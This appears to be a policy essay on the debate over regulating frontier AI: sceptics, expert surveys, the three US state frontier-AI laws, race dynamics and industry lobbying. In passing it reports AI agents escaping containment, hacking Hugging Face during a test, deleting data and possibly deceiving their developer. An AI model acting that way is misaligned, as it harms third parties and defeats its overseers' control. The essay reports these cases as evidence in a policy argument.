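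In its reply, the AI Futures Project also rejects the distinction between speculative risks and other risks. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI is the harder case, but only by degree. It compares Narayanan and Kapoor to people who argued in early March 2020 that a coronavirus pandemic was too speculative to worry about, because the virus might not spread elsewhere as it had in Wuhan. It says those people mistakenly treated great uncertainty as proof of safety.

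The comparison is a little unfair, because there had been pandemics before and doctors could count the cases as they rose. The AI Futures Project itself mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which came to nothing. Still, people who wanted to wait for more evidence in March 2020 were also acting on a guess about what would happen, and they guessed wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their position since. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they called their worldview almost tautological, and found it strange that disappointment with a single model, GPT-5, had won them converts. But a view that modest is also hard to refute. Their fullest policy essay since then, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), came out on 21 May. A measure is "extraordinary", in their terms, to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has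 occurred, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They argue that such measures would buy little time. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas rivals can match the best AI models within months. (MIRI's draft treaty assumes the opposite, that advanced chips can serve as the bottleneck.)

The essay concedes that attackers are not held back by organisations' slow adoption of AI, that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and that the US government is bad at the patient work resilience requires. It discusses hacking and biological weapons but does not return to loss of control. The next day, in their newsletter, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues accepted that there was "mounting evidence" that AI agents could work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

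### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out how experts who fear an AI catastrophe differ from those who don't. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds were academics. Only about ten were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. Respondents rated their familiarity with four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, and said how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. They then read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and rated the statements again.

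About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, and 42% thought that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to worry about. Field found that respondents fell into two groups, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

The respondents least familiar with safety concepts were the least worried. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, which includes the idea that staying switched on helps an AI achieve almost any goal. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", or supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

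Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, explaining the argument should make more people worry, as the precondition view predicts. But causation could run the other way, because people who already fear AI are more likely to read about AI safety. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about who joins the field fits this explanation. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could say that alarm comes from not knowing how the systems work.

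The survey doesn't show which of the two readings is right. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their answers. Assigning passages at random is a better test of whether information changes minds, and the passages had no clear effect. However, only 87 people got past that stage, roughly 22 for each passage, so Field could have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes of reading is also a weaker treatment than a conversation with someone who answers questions.

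### What sceptics have told legislators

On 6 December 2023, Omaar (2023) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, gave a statement to a US Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios". Omaar compared fears about "God-like AI" with earlier fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the earth. That did not happen, and Omaar said that halting physics research as a precaution would have been misguided.

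The comparison is weaker than it looks, because physicists had good grounds to dismiss the black hole: cosmic rays have been striking the earth at higher energies for billions of years. Nobody has a comparable argument about superintelligence. Without a tested theory, the danger is hard to prove or rule out.

Omaar conceded that policymakers could not know which experts were right, and should therefore take the potential risks seriously. The statement proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which would devise tests for artificial general intelligence (AGI), watch for its arrival and plan whom to notify. Three years later, such an institute would struggle to decide when to raise the alarm. Lin (2026), in *Intelligence as Infrastructure*, writes that machines now do mathematics better than any person who has ever lived. Lin cites a machine-checked proof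 of the Riemann hypothesis in November and more than 700 mathematical papers that OpenAI released in October. Lin says that superintelligence looks closer than ever to mathematicians, but that many experimental scientists feel very differently.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, spoke to the UK parliamentary group on AI on 26 January 2026. According to CMS's *Yan LeCun in conversation with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the session, he said AI was very far from matching human intelligence. He argued that people overrate it because it handles language, which consists of discrete symbols and is simple compared with the messy physical world. He compared worrying about superintelligence now to worrying about turbojets in 1915. LeCun supported some regulation of how people deploy AI, but said regulating research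 would kill open source and help the biggest companies control the rules, and that a bill to regulate the technology itself would be "hurtful".

None of the other three witnesses asked for a general AI law either. Mihaela van der Schaar, a professor of machine learning, said that regulators needed to understand the technology fully, which they could do without being convinced that it poses an existential risk.

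The mathematical results later that year are consistent with LeCun's distinction, since mathematics also consists of symbols. But computer networks do too, and the agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did not need to understand the physical world. LeCun also told the group that future AI would not be agentic, because agents are too difficult to control, so his reassurance depends partly on companies giving up a kind of system they are still building.

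### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the main reply to the sceptics, which is the "evidence dilemma". The evidence is incomplete, but a government can make a mistake by waiting for proof as well as by acting too early. Which mistake is worse depends on how easily a country can undo each one.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite encryption as a warning against acting early. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving officials access to private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Court rulings and executive action later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The example also shows that a country can recover from a bad rule, which it could not do from extinction. However, a worldwide ban on superintelligence would be harder to reverse than a rule about software exports,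 and Narayanan and Kapoor fear that such measures would permanently expand government power.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, compares demands for evidence before regulating AI to those the tobacco industry used in the 1960s, and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s, to delay regulation. It argues that the first rules should produce evidence, because too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. AI companies hold much of the relevant information, so a legislature that waits for proof without requiring disclosure may wait indefinitely.

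Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend "evidence-seeking policies", including transparency requirements. So both sides support disclosure, but they disagree about whether a government may limit development before the evidence is available.

### What would change each side's mind

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains that some sceptics name a new test for when to worry about AI each time an old one is met. Twenty years ago, many computer scientists said they would worry once AI agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites and solved the most famous problems in mathematics. Aaronson points out that all of this has now happened.

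The charge doesn't quite fit Narayanan and Kapoor, who never said that a mathematical proof would change their minds. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit in either field should lie at the human level, and points out that better methods have improved forecasting since the 1980s. A fair test of persuasion would have to put people at risk of a real loss, since Narayanan and Kapoor objected to experiments that risked only an opinion or a £20 bonus. If AI passed such a test, they would have to reconsider how easily people can keep control of AI, because they say that control is more tractable if superhuman persuasion is an unfounded worry.

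They also suggested tracking how quickly organisations adopt AI for consequential work. The Hugging Face hack should also trouble them, because they expect early tests to expose a dangerous system before it can do serious harm, but those agents attacked an outside company during a test.

The other side has made predictions that could fail too. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three of them: that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. A sceptic can accept the direction each one predicts but doubt the speed. In September 2026 the writer Ramez Naam argued that no intelligence explosion was imminent (Smith, 2026, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*). In its 2025 reply, the AI Futures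 Project expected AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. If AI does most AI research by 2035 and progress has not sped up, the case for urgent limits will be much weaker.

Years without a disaster would be less informative, because AI systems in those years might have been too weak to cause one. It would be more reassuring if systems that could escape human control consistently passed up many real chances to do so, and if researchers could tell that the systems were not just waiting for a better one.

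## The view that rules need not wait for agreement on extinction

ControlAI and the Princeton sceptics disagree about how dangerous AI is, but both expect a government to settle that question before deciding how far to restrain AI companies. Some legal scholars argue that a government can start without an answer, because legislators often act on serious risks of unknown size, and because many useful measures impose a small enough burden that people who doubt extinction risk can support them. Since September 2025, three American states have passed laws that test this argument.

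### Acting on a risk that nobody can measure

Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay on extinction probabilities a few weeks after it was published. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) imagines government scientists who report that a new technology could do enormous harm to civilians. They can't say how likely the harm is, but most researchers in their field share their fear. Tokson thinks only "the most radical libertarian" would tell the regulator to wait for a precise figure.

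Tokson cites climate change, pandemics and genetic modification as precedents where governments have made rules based on estimates and guesses, but concedes that AI is more uncertain than any of them. Climate scientists had temperature records, and epidemiologists had earlier outbreaks. Genetic modification is probably the closest parallel. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health restricted the gene-splicing experiments it funded, before any had hurt anyone. It relaxed the rules over the following years as scientists became less worried.

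Tokson also rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that controversial beliefs can't justify limits on freedom, because that principle would rule out many existing laws. Legislatures pass minimum wages and drug bans, for example, even though reasonable people reject the beliefs behind them.

For a technology with a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe, Tokson recommends maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst result of regulating is slower growth, and the worst result of not regulating is a catastrophe, maximin favours regulating, however unlikely the catastrophe is. Tokson therefore limits it to nontrivial risks. Maximin gives no clear answer if a catastrophe is possible under both policies. Winter and Bullock, two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, point out in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that authoritarian states would probably continue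 research that democracies had restricted, and that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic.

Tokson also argues that estimates of extinction risk have some value. A forecaster can break the scenario into steps and look for comparable cases at each one. For example, AI already beats people at chess and Go, a system that developers trained to sort data learned to delete it instead, and humans have driven many less capable species extinct. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives an overall figure. If superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving, a 20% chance of being misaligned if it arrives, and a 10% chance of killing everyone if it is misaligned, the overall risk is 1%. Breaking the estimate down this way makes it easier to debate but hardly more precise. If each true figure could be half or double the guess, the overall risk could be anywhere from about 0.1% to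 8%.

Expert opinion is also less settled than Tokson suggests. In the survey Tokson relies on, most AI experts gave a probability of 10% or more, but the median among experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament was 3%. A legislator can accept Tokson's argument without choosing between these estimates, but must take catastrophe seriously enough to give something up to avoid it. Taking it that seriously is already a weak form of conviction, so the argument weakens the sceptics' position more than ControlAI's.

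### Building the institutions first

A second argument depends less on how likely a catastrophe is. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, starts from the time it takes to build a competent regulator:

1. AI might have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two.
2. If it does, governments may have to intervene heavily.
3. In the United States, the federal government would almost certainly have to do this, because the states have far less expertise and money, and national security is not their job.
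4. No government can build the necessary expertise in days or even months.
5. The federal government should therefore start building it now.

The first two steps are only claims that something might happen, and extinction appears in none of the five. Someone who expects AI-assisted hacking to be the worst harm from AI can accept all of them.

Winter and Bullock call the resulting strategy "radical optionality". A government would avoid heavy rules for now but prepare to impose them well. It would require companies to report on their models, protect whistleblowers, test models, hire experts and help AI companies guard against theft. The burden on companies would be small. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, and the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. The strategy is "radical" because it would require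 large public spending. Winter and Bullock would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money on a given measure, because they think a 5% chance of improving how the world handles the most important invention in history would be worth far more.

ControlAI wants lawmakers to be convinced of the risk first, then pass strong laws and set up institutions to enforce them. Bullock would set up the institutions first. Their staff would gather information to help the government understand the risk before it decided whether strong laws were needed. Britain's experience partly supports this order. Its AI Security Institute, which has roughly ten times the funding of CAISI according to Winter and Bullock, briefed Andy Burnham before he issued his warning in November 2026. But Britain founded the institute in 2023, during an earlier wave of concern about AI, so some concern came before the institution too.

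Funding is one difficulty with Bullock's sequence. Winter and Bullock say that almost any spending makes sense for governments that "genuinely accept" that AI could soon transform the world. A legislature that doesn't accept this will presumably fund only a small office. Legislators therefore need some concern about AI first, although it can be about hacking or competition with China instead of extinction.

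The other difficulty is deciding when to use the new powers. A reader raised this in response to a shorter version of the argument, which Bullock (2026) wrote for the newsletter AI Frontiers. An agency may know exactly how dangerous a model is and still answer to a president who calls the danger a hoax. Bullock admits that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who oversees CAISI, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. But he replies that the legal powers would at least be ready if the government changed its mind. Without such preparation, a government may still act, but clumsily. He gives the example of June 2026, when the Trump administration, apparently taken by surprise, used export controls in a way that forced Anthropic to withdraw a new model from public use.

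### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (AISMA) come closest to testing these arguments. All three apply to developers of frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

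The laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk, given in full in AGORA's online copy of the California law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user. This definition covers an AI that escapes and kills everyone, but it also covers one that kills 51 people, so a legislator can vote for the law without having a view on extinction.

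Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally. This matters because a model can be dangerous before customers can use it. The law forbids false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger.

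New York's legislature passed a harsher bill, which Governor Kathy Hochul approved in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains. The maximum fines fell from $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the law.

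Illinois added the toughest requirement, a yearly independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor see unredacted documents and bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish the report with redactions. The audit requirement starts in 2028, a year after the rest of the law begins to take effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

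| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (AISMA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

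The penalties are small for the companies concerned. Even for a developer with only $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue. The reporting duty is also narrow. In California and Illinois, a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 apparently injured nobody, so under such a rule OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

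### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California had tried to go much further in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, a developer would have needed safeguards before training a model, including a way to shut it down completely. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and a new state board would have kept the rules up to date. If a model caused deaths or serious damage, the developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing that trained it, rising to 30% for a repeat offence.

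Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, and that he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. He objected that the bill lacked a basis in evidence and could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest models.

Events soon supported him on the second point. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million, excluding the cost of earlier research, on the final training run of the model it was built on. Winter and Bullock say this made SB 1047's $100 million threshold more or less obsolete within months. Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (2026) uses the same problem to object to early legislation in general, arguing that any AI law from 2024 would be badly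 out of date by March 2026 and that most members of Congress know little about the main issues anyway. Winter and Bullock would instead let an agency update the definitions. California removed such a power from SB 53, so its Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

SB 53 also covers only very large models, yet Newsom signed it, so his objection about size can't explain why he accepted one bill and not the other. The bills differed most clearly in what they demanded. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on frontier AI policy, which emphasized transparency. Wiener based SB 53 on its recommendations. The legislature then weakened the bill by removing a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1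 million. Anthropic supported the bill. The state Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to 0.

*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals failed elsewhere too, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. None of the later bills it examined in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan revived the shutdown requirement.

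Belief in extinction risk does not seem to have decided these votes. The California committee's analysis cited the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, but also described considerable expert disagreement about rogue AI and a small but growing body of evidence. The law's stated reasons include hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but not extinction. In Illinois, the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, stressed that the harms were not theoretical. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that he cited a mass shooting he described as AI-inspired, an attack on a water utility, and Anthropic's Mythos, a model with hacking abilities that the company considered too dangerous to release to the public. The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators opposed it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported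 it.

Some of these legislators may privately fear extinction, even if they gave other reasons in public. Belief in the risk may also have mattered before the bills came to a vote. AI safety groups supported SB 53, and the advocacy group Secure AI helped shape the Illinois bill. A few people who worry about the worst outcomes can write and promote a bill that hundreds of legislators then pass for other reasons. ControlAI's account of how laws come about hardly allows for this.

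### How little a company can publish

A law can pass easily because it changes little. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to ten topics, including cybersecurity, incident response and the internal use of their models, but sets no minimum standard for what they do about them. Bullock's example is xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, which complies by publishing a "barebones" framework that describes its precautions in brief and general terms. Bullock sees no realistic way for California to make xAI match its competitors.

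Musk has often warned in public about the existential risk from superintelligence, but his awareness of the risk evidently did not lead his company, xAI, to write a detailed framework. The law also gives xAI little reason to write one, because California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, and a company that commits to less runs less risk of a fine.

Illinois's audits address only part of this problem. The auditor checks whether a developer has followed the law and its own framework, and recommends improvements where it has not. Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, told Dougherty that a company could do everything its framework promised and still release something risky. The law bars a developer from tying an auditor's pay to the result, but the developer still chooses which auditor to hire the next year. Bullock therefore expects a "race to the bottom", in which auditors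 compete to give their customers the least trouble.

Bullock thinks the Illinois law is well drafted, and he blames a lack of competence, since Illinois has no agency able to run a complicated auditing programme for technology companies based in other states. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would let federal officials license auditors and set minimum standards for frameworks. The Illinois case supports his argument that institutions matter more than the wording of the first rules. It also means that the state laws are a poor test of how much a well-staffed regulator could do with the same powers.

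### Whether existing law is enough

Some critics doubt that governments need new AI laws. Consumer protection law already forbids companies to deceive customers, competition law limits deals between rivals, and people can sue a company whose product injures them. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) ask, "Why panic when you could just use existing laws?" They wrote in September 2026, after two researchers had warned of extinction, and thought mass panic was the worst possible setting for making policy. They also criticised the leading AI companies' plans to regulate themselves jointly as "cartelization". People who want the companies to slow down together face a related difficulty, because competition law might prevent it.

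Existing laws have some advantages over new ones. Courts and regulators already know how to apply them, they cover small companies as well as large ones, and nobody has to predict which models will be dangerous. The possibility of paying damages can also make a company careful before any harm occurs.

But much of this law takes effect only after someone has suffered harm. That works for cars, because a court can order compensation for people injured by a faulty car, which gives other manufacturers a reason to fix the same fault. It works badly for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Liability for a trillion-dollar disaster therefore deters it little more than liability for one just large enough to bankrupt it, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue. Regulators can act earlier against a false claim about safety, but a company that openly admits its model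 is dangerous hasn't made one. Winter and Bullock give the example of an early version of Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software. Releasing a similar model without warning would probably have been legal.

Some lawyers would repair liability law instead of replacing it. In AI Frontiers, Bullock mentions a proposal by Gabriel Weil that would make AI companies pay for certain harms even if they had not been careless, add punitive damages, and require them to carry insurance. Insurers would have to price the danger before anything went wrong, and could refuse to cover a reckless company. But to set a price, they would need the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can make. A legislature would probably also have to pass parts of this scheme, so it is not really a case for relying on existing law. A legislature could equally well reduce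 liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill, would have protected frontier developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published safety documents.

### How much conviction a rule needs

The state laws count against the strictest version of the precondition view, which holds that governments must understand extinction risk before they can make any effective rule. Three legislatures passed binding rules on frontier AI, by large majorities, without agreeing that it could kill everyone. A defender of the view can reply that these rules aren't effective. There is little evidence either way so far, because California's law has been in force for less than a year, its first annual report on incidents is due in 2027, and Illinois's audits won't begin until 2028.

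The more modest claim, that governments need to be convinced of the extinction risk only for strong measures, still stands. None of the three laws lets an official stop a company from training or releasing a model, and SB 1047, which would have prohibited some releases, failed. But its failure doesn't prove that a lack of conviction was the cause, because Newsom said he shared the concern and many companies opposed the bill. The European Union's rules also show that a legislature can go beyond these American laws for reasons that include human rights and the environment. CSIS found that the EU rules cover more models and a wider set of harms than any state law.

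There is some evidence that mild rules can lead to stronger ones. California dropped compulsory audits in 2025, and Illinois adopted them ten months later in a law that otherwise follows California's closely. This counts slightly against Samin's argument that early rules make better ones harder to pass. But a ban on superintelligence is a much stronger measure than an audit, and nobody has yet shown that a legislature can move from one to the other without becoming more worried. Bullock himself predicts that states will pass laws that were politically unrealistic in 2026 as the risks become "more difficult to deny". He expects legislators to be persuaded by evidence, while ControlAI hopes to persuade them through briefings.

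## The view that money and rivalry, not ignorance, block regulation

On another view, many officials already understand enough to restrain AI companies but do nothing because restraint would mean losing donors, economic growth or an advantage over a rival country. If so, evidence and briefings can change what legislators believe without leading them to regulate, and ControlAI could brief every member of every parliament and still not get its ban.

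The heads of the AI companies are the clearest example of people who know about the danger and keep building AI anyway. Several of them signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in 2023, and their companies have built more powerful models ever since. Some politicians are in a similar position. President Macron, for example, wants states to be able to audit frontier models but also wants France to compete in building them.

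### Why two companies race when both would rather stop

Suppose companies A and B share a market worth 100, and each can either hold back or race. If they make the same choice, each earns 50. If only one races, it earns 90 and the other earns 10. But each company that races adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost each of them 200. Each company's average loss from catastrophe is therefore 20 (10% of 200) if one races and 40 if both do.

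| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 50, B 50 | A −10, B 70 |
| **A races** | A 70, B −10 | A 10, B 10 |

If B holds back, A gets 70 by racing and 50 by holding back. If B races, A gets 10 by racing and −10 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for each company whatever the other does. Both race and get 10 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

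Now suppose the companies once believed each racer added only 5 points of risk, then learned from a briefing that the risk was higher. Before the briefing, racing was worth 30 more to each company than holding back. Afterward, they understand the danger better and expect a worse result, but they still race because racing is worth 20 more.

This is one answer to Troy Downing, a Republican congressman who used to be a research scientist. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) quotes him as saying that the executives who predict doom could stop "in their own shops, so there's something else going on". He may be right, but a sincere executive might also keep going, because a company that stopped alone would fall from 10 to −10 while its rival rose to 70.

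If both companies were sure to face a penalty of more than 20 for racing, they would hold back and be better off. If inspectors caught only half of the violations, the penalty would have to exceed 40. The fines in the American state laws are far too small for this, and those laws don't forbid racing anyway. Two countries can face the same payoffs as the two companies, but no higher authority can fine the United States and China, so they would have to inspect and punish each other.

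Understanding still matters if the perceived danger is great enough. A company that thought its racing added more than 20 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe would do better to stop, even if its rival did not, because a 20% chance of losing 200 is an expected loss of 40, which is all that racing adds to its earnings. A bigger catastrophe lowers that threshold. A loss of 200 is only four times what a company earns when both hold back, and people who expected to die with their families would presumably count the loss as far greater. Yudkowsky and Soares believe roughly this about superintelligence. In their view, governments wrongly think they are in a prisoner's dilemma because they underestimate the danger.

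However, even very frightened people may race if they think that stopping alone would achieve nothing. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% whether one company races or both do, because a single superintelligence is enough. Any race then lowers each company's payoff by 60. If B holds back, A gets 50 by holding back and only 30 by racing. If B races, A gets −50 by holding back and −10 by racing. Each company will now hold back if it is confident that the other will. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Conviction about the danger helps, as does common knowledge of that conviction, but each company still needs some way to check on the other.

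The numbers are invented, and a real race has more than two entrants, which makes agreement harder. But the example shows that the rivalry view and the precondition view can both be right, at different levels of alarm. A small increase in understanding may change nothing, while a large one could make an agreement possible.

### What lobbying figures show

Legislators don't share in the companies' profits, but they have their own reasons not to regulate. If they vote to limit AI, companies may immediately respond by funding an opponent or building a data centre elsewhere. If the limits prevent a disaster, few voters will thank them for something that never happened. The companies, by contrast, are few and have a great deal at stake, so they can easily justify paying lobbyists.

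British ministers have heard far more from the AI industry than from anyone else. lgonza and a co-author reviewed the meetings ministers disclosed from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, and found at least 530 on AI that involved industry. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, held 314 of these, about five a week. Industry voices outnumbered others there by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department, while all non-industry groups combined had 28.

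Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped found, and they published the count as part of a case for giving ControlAI more money. They acknowledge this conflict of interest and that meeting companies is part of a minister's job. The true total is probably higher, because the government does not disclose informal contacts or meetings with special advisers. But the count doesn't show what the companies asked for, and many of the meetings were presumably about investment or data centres.

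American figures have similar problems. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, quotes a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for four companies in 2024: 126 for Amazon, 90 for Alphabet, 65 for Meta and 18 for OpenAI. Amazon also lobbies about taxes, deliveries and labour law, so the total is a poor measure of AI lobbying. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 3,570 people, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI issues at least once in 2025, but it included anyone who reported lobbying on data centres or autonomous vehicles. In a post about a similar count, Argyll found it hard to believe that 11% of federal lobbyists were already working on AI in 2023.

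Spending on AI lobbying has certainly risen, reaching a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). In *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), POGO calculated from company disclosures that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

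These totals show how much the companies care about the rules, but not which rules they want. Anthropic, which campaigns for stronger safeguards, spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Public Citizen says that lobbyists have "effectively throttled" federal regulation. That may be true, but the figures would look much the same if companies had hired more lobbyists because regulation was becoming more likely.

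The industry also loses sometimes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The Markup (2025) reported that senators had already shortened the ban to five years and limited it to states that wanted a share of $500 million in federal funding. Later that year President Trump tried to block state AI rules without Congress by issuing an executive order.

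### What campaign money bought in 2026

Campaign money can frighten politicians as well as help them. A super PAC is an American political committee that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, Fairshake, took credit for the defeat of Sherrod Brown, a senator from Ohio who wanted stricter rules for the industry. AI companies and investors copied the approach. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, they gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

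Donors funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, favours light regulation and preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Public First, which has significant support from Anthropic, favours stronger safeguards. Its non-profit arm had raised $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

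More than a quarter of that went on one contest, the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district in June. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act. Public First spent more, about $15 million, to support him, but he came second. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law, according to WYSU (2026), so supporting it evidently did not ruin his chances, even if Bores's defeat looks like a warning to other legislators. Lasher was also the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million in support of him, Fortune (2026) reported.

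Voters' anger about data centres then made the industry's support less welcome. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of the committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most they spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. The day after the election, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nine losses for the committees' side in the twelve decided competitive races where AI or cryptocurrency committees had spent money, although most of that money came from the cryptocurrency industry. Brown won back a Senate seat despite $64 million in cryptocurrency industry spending.

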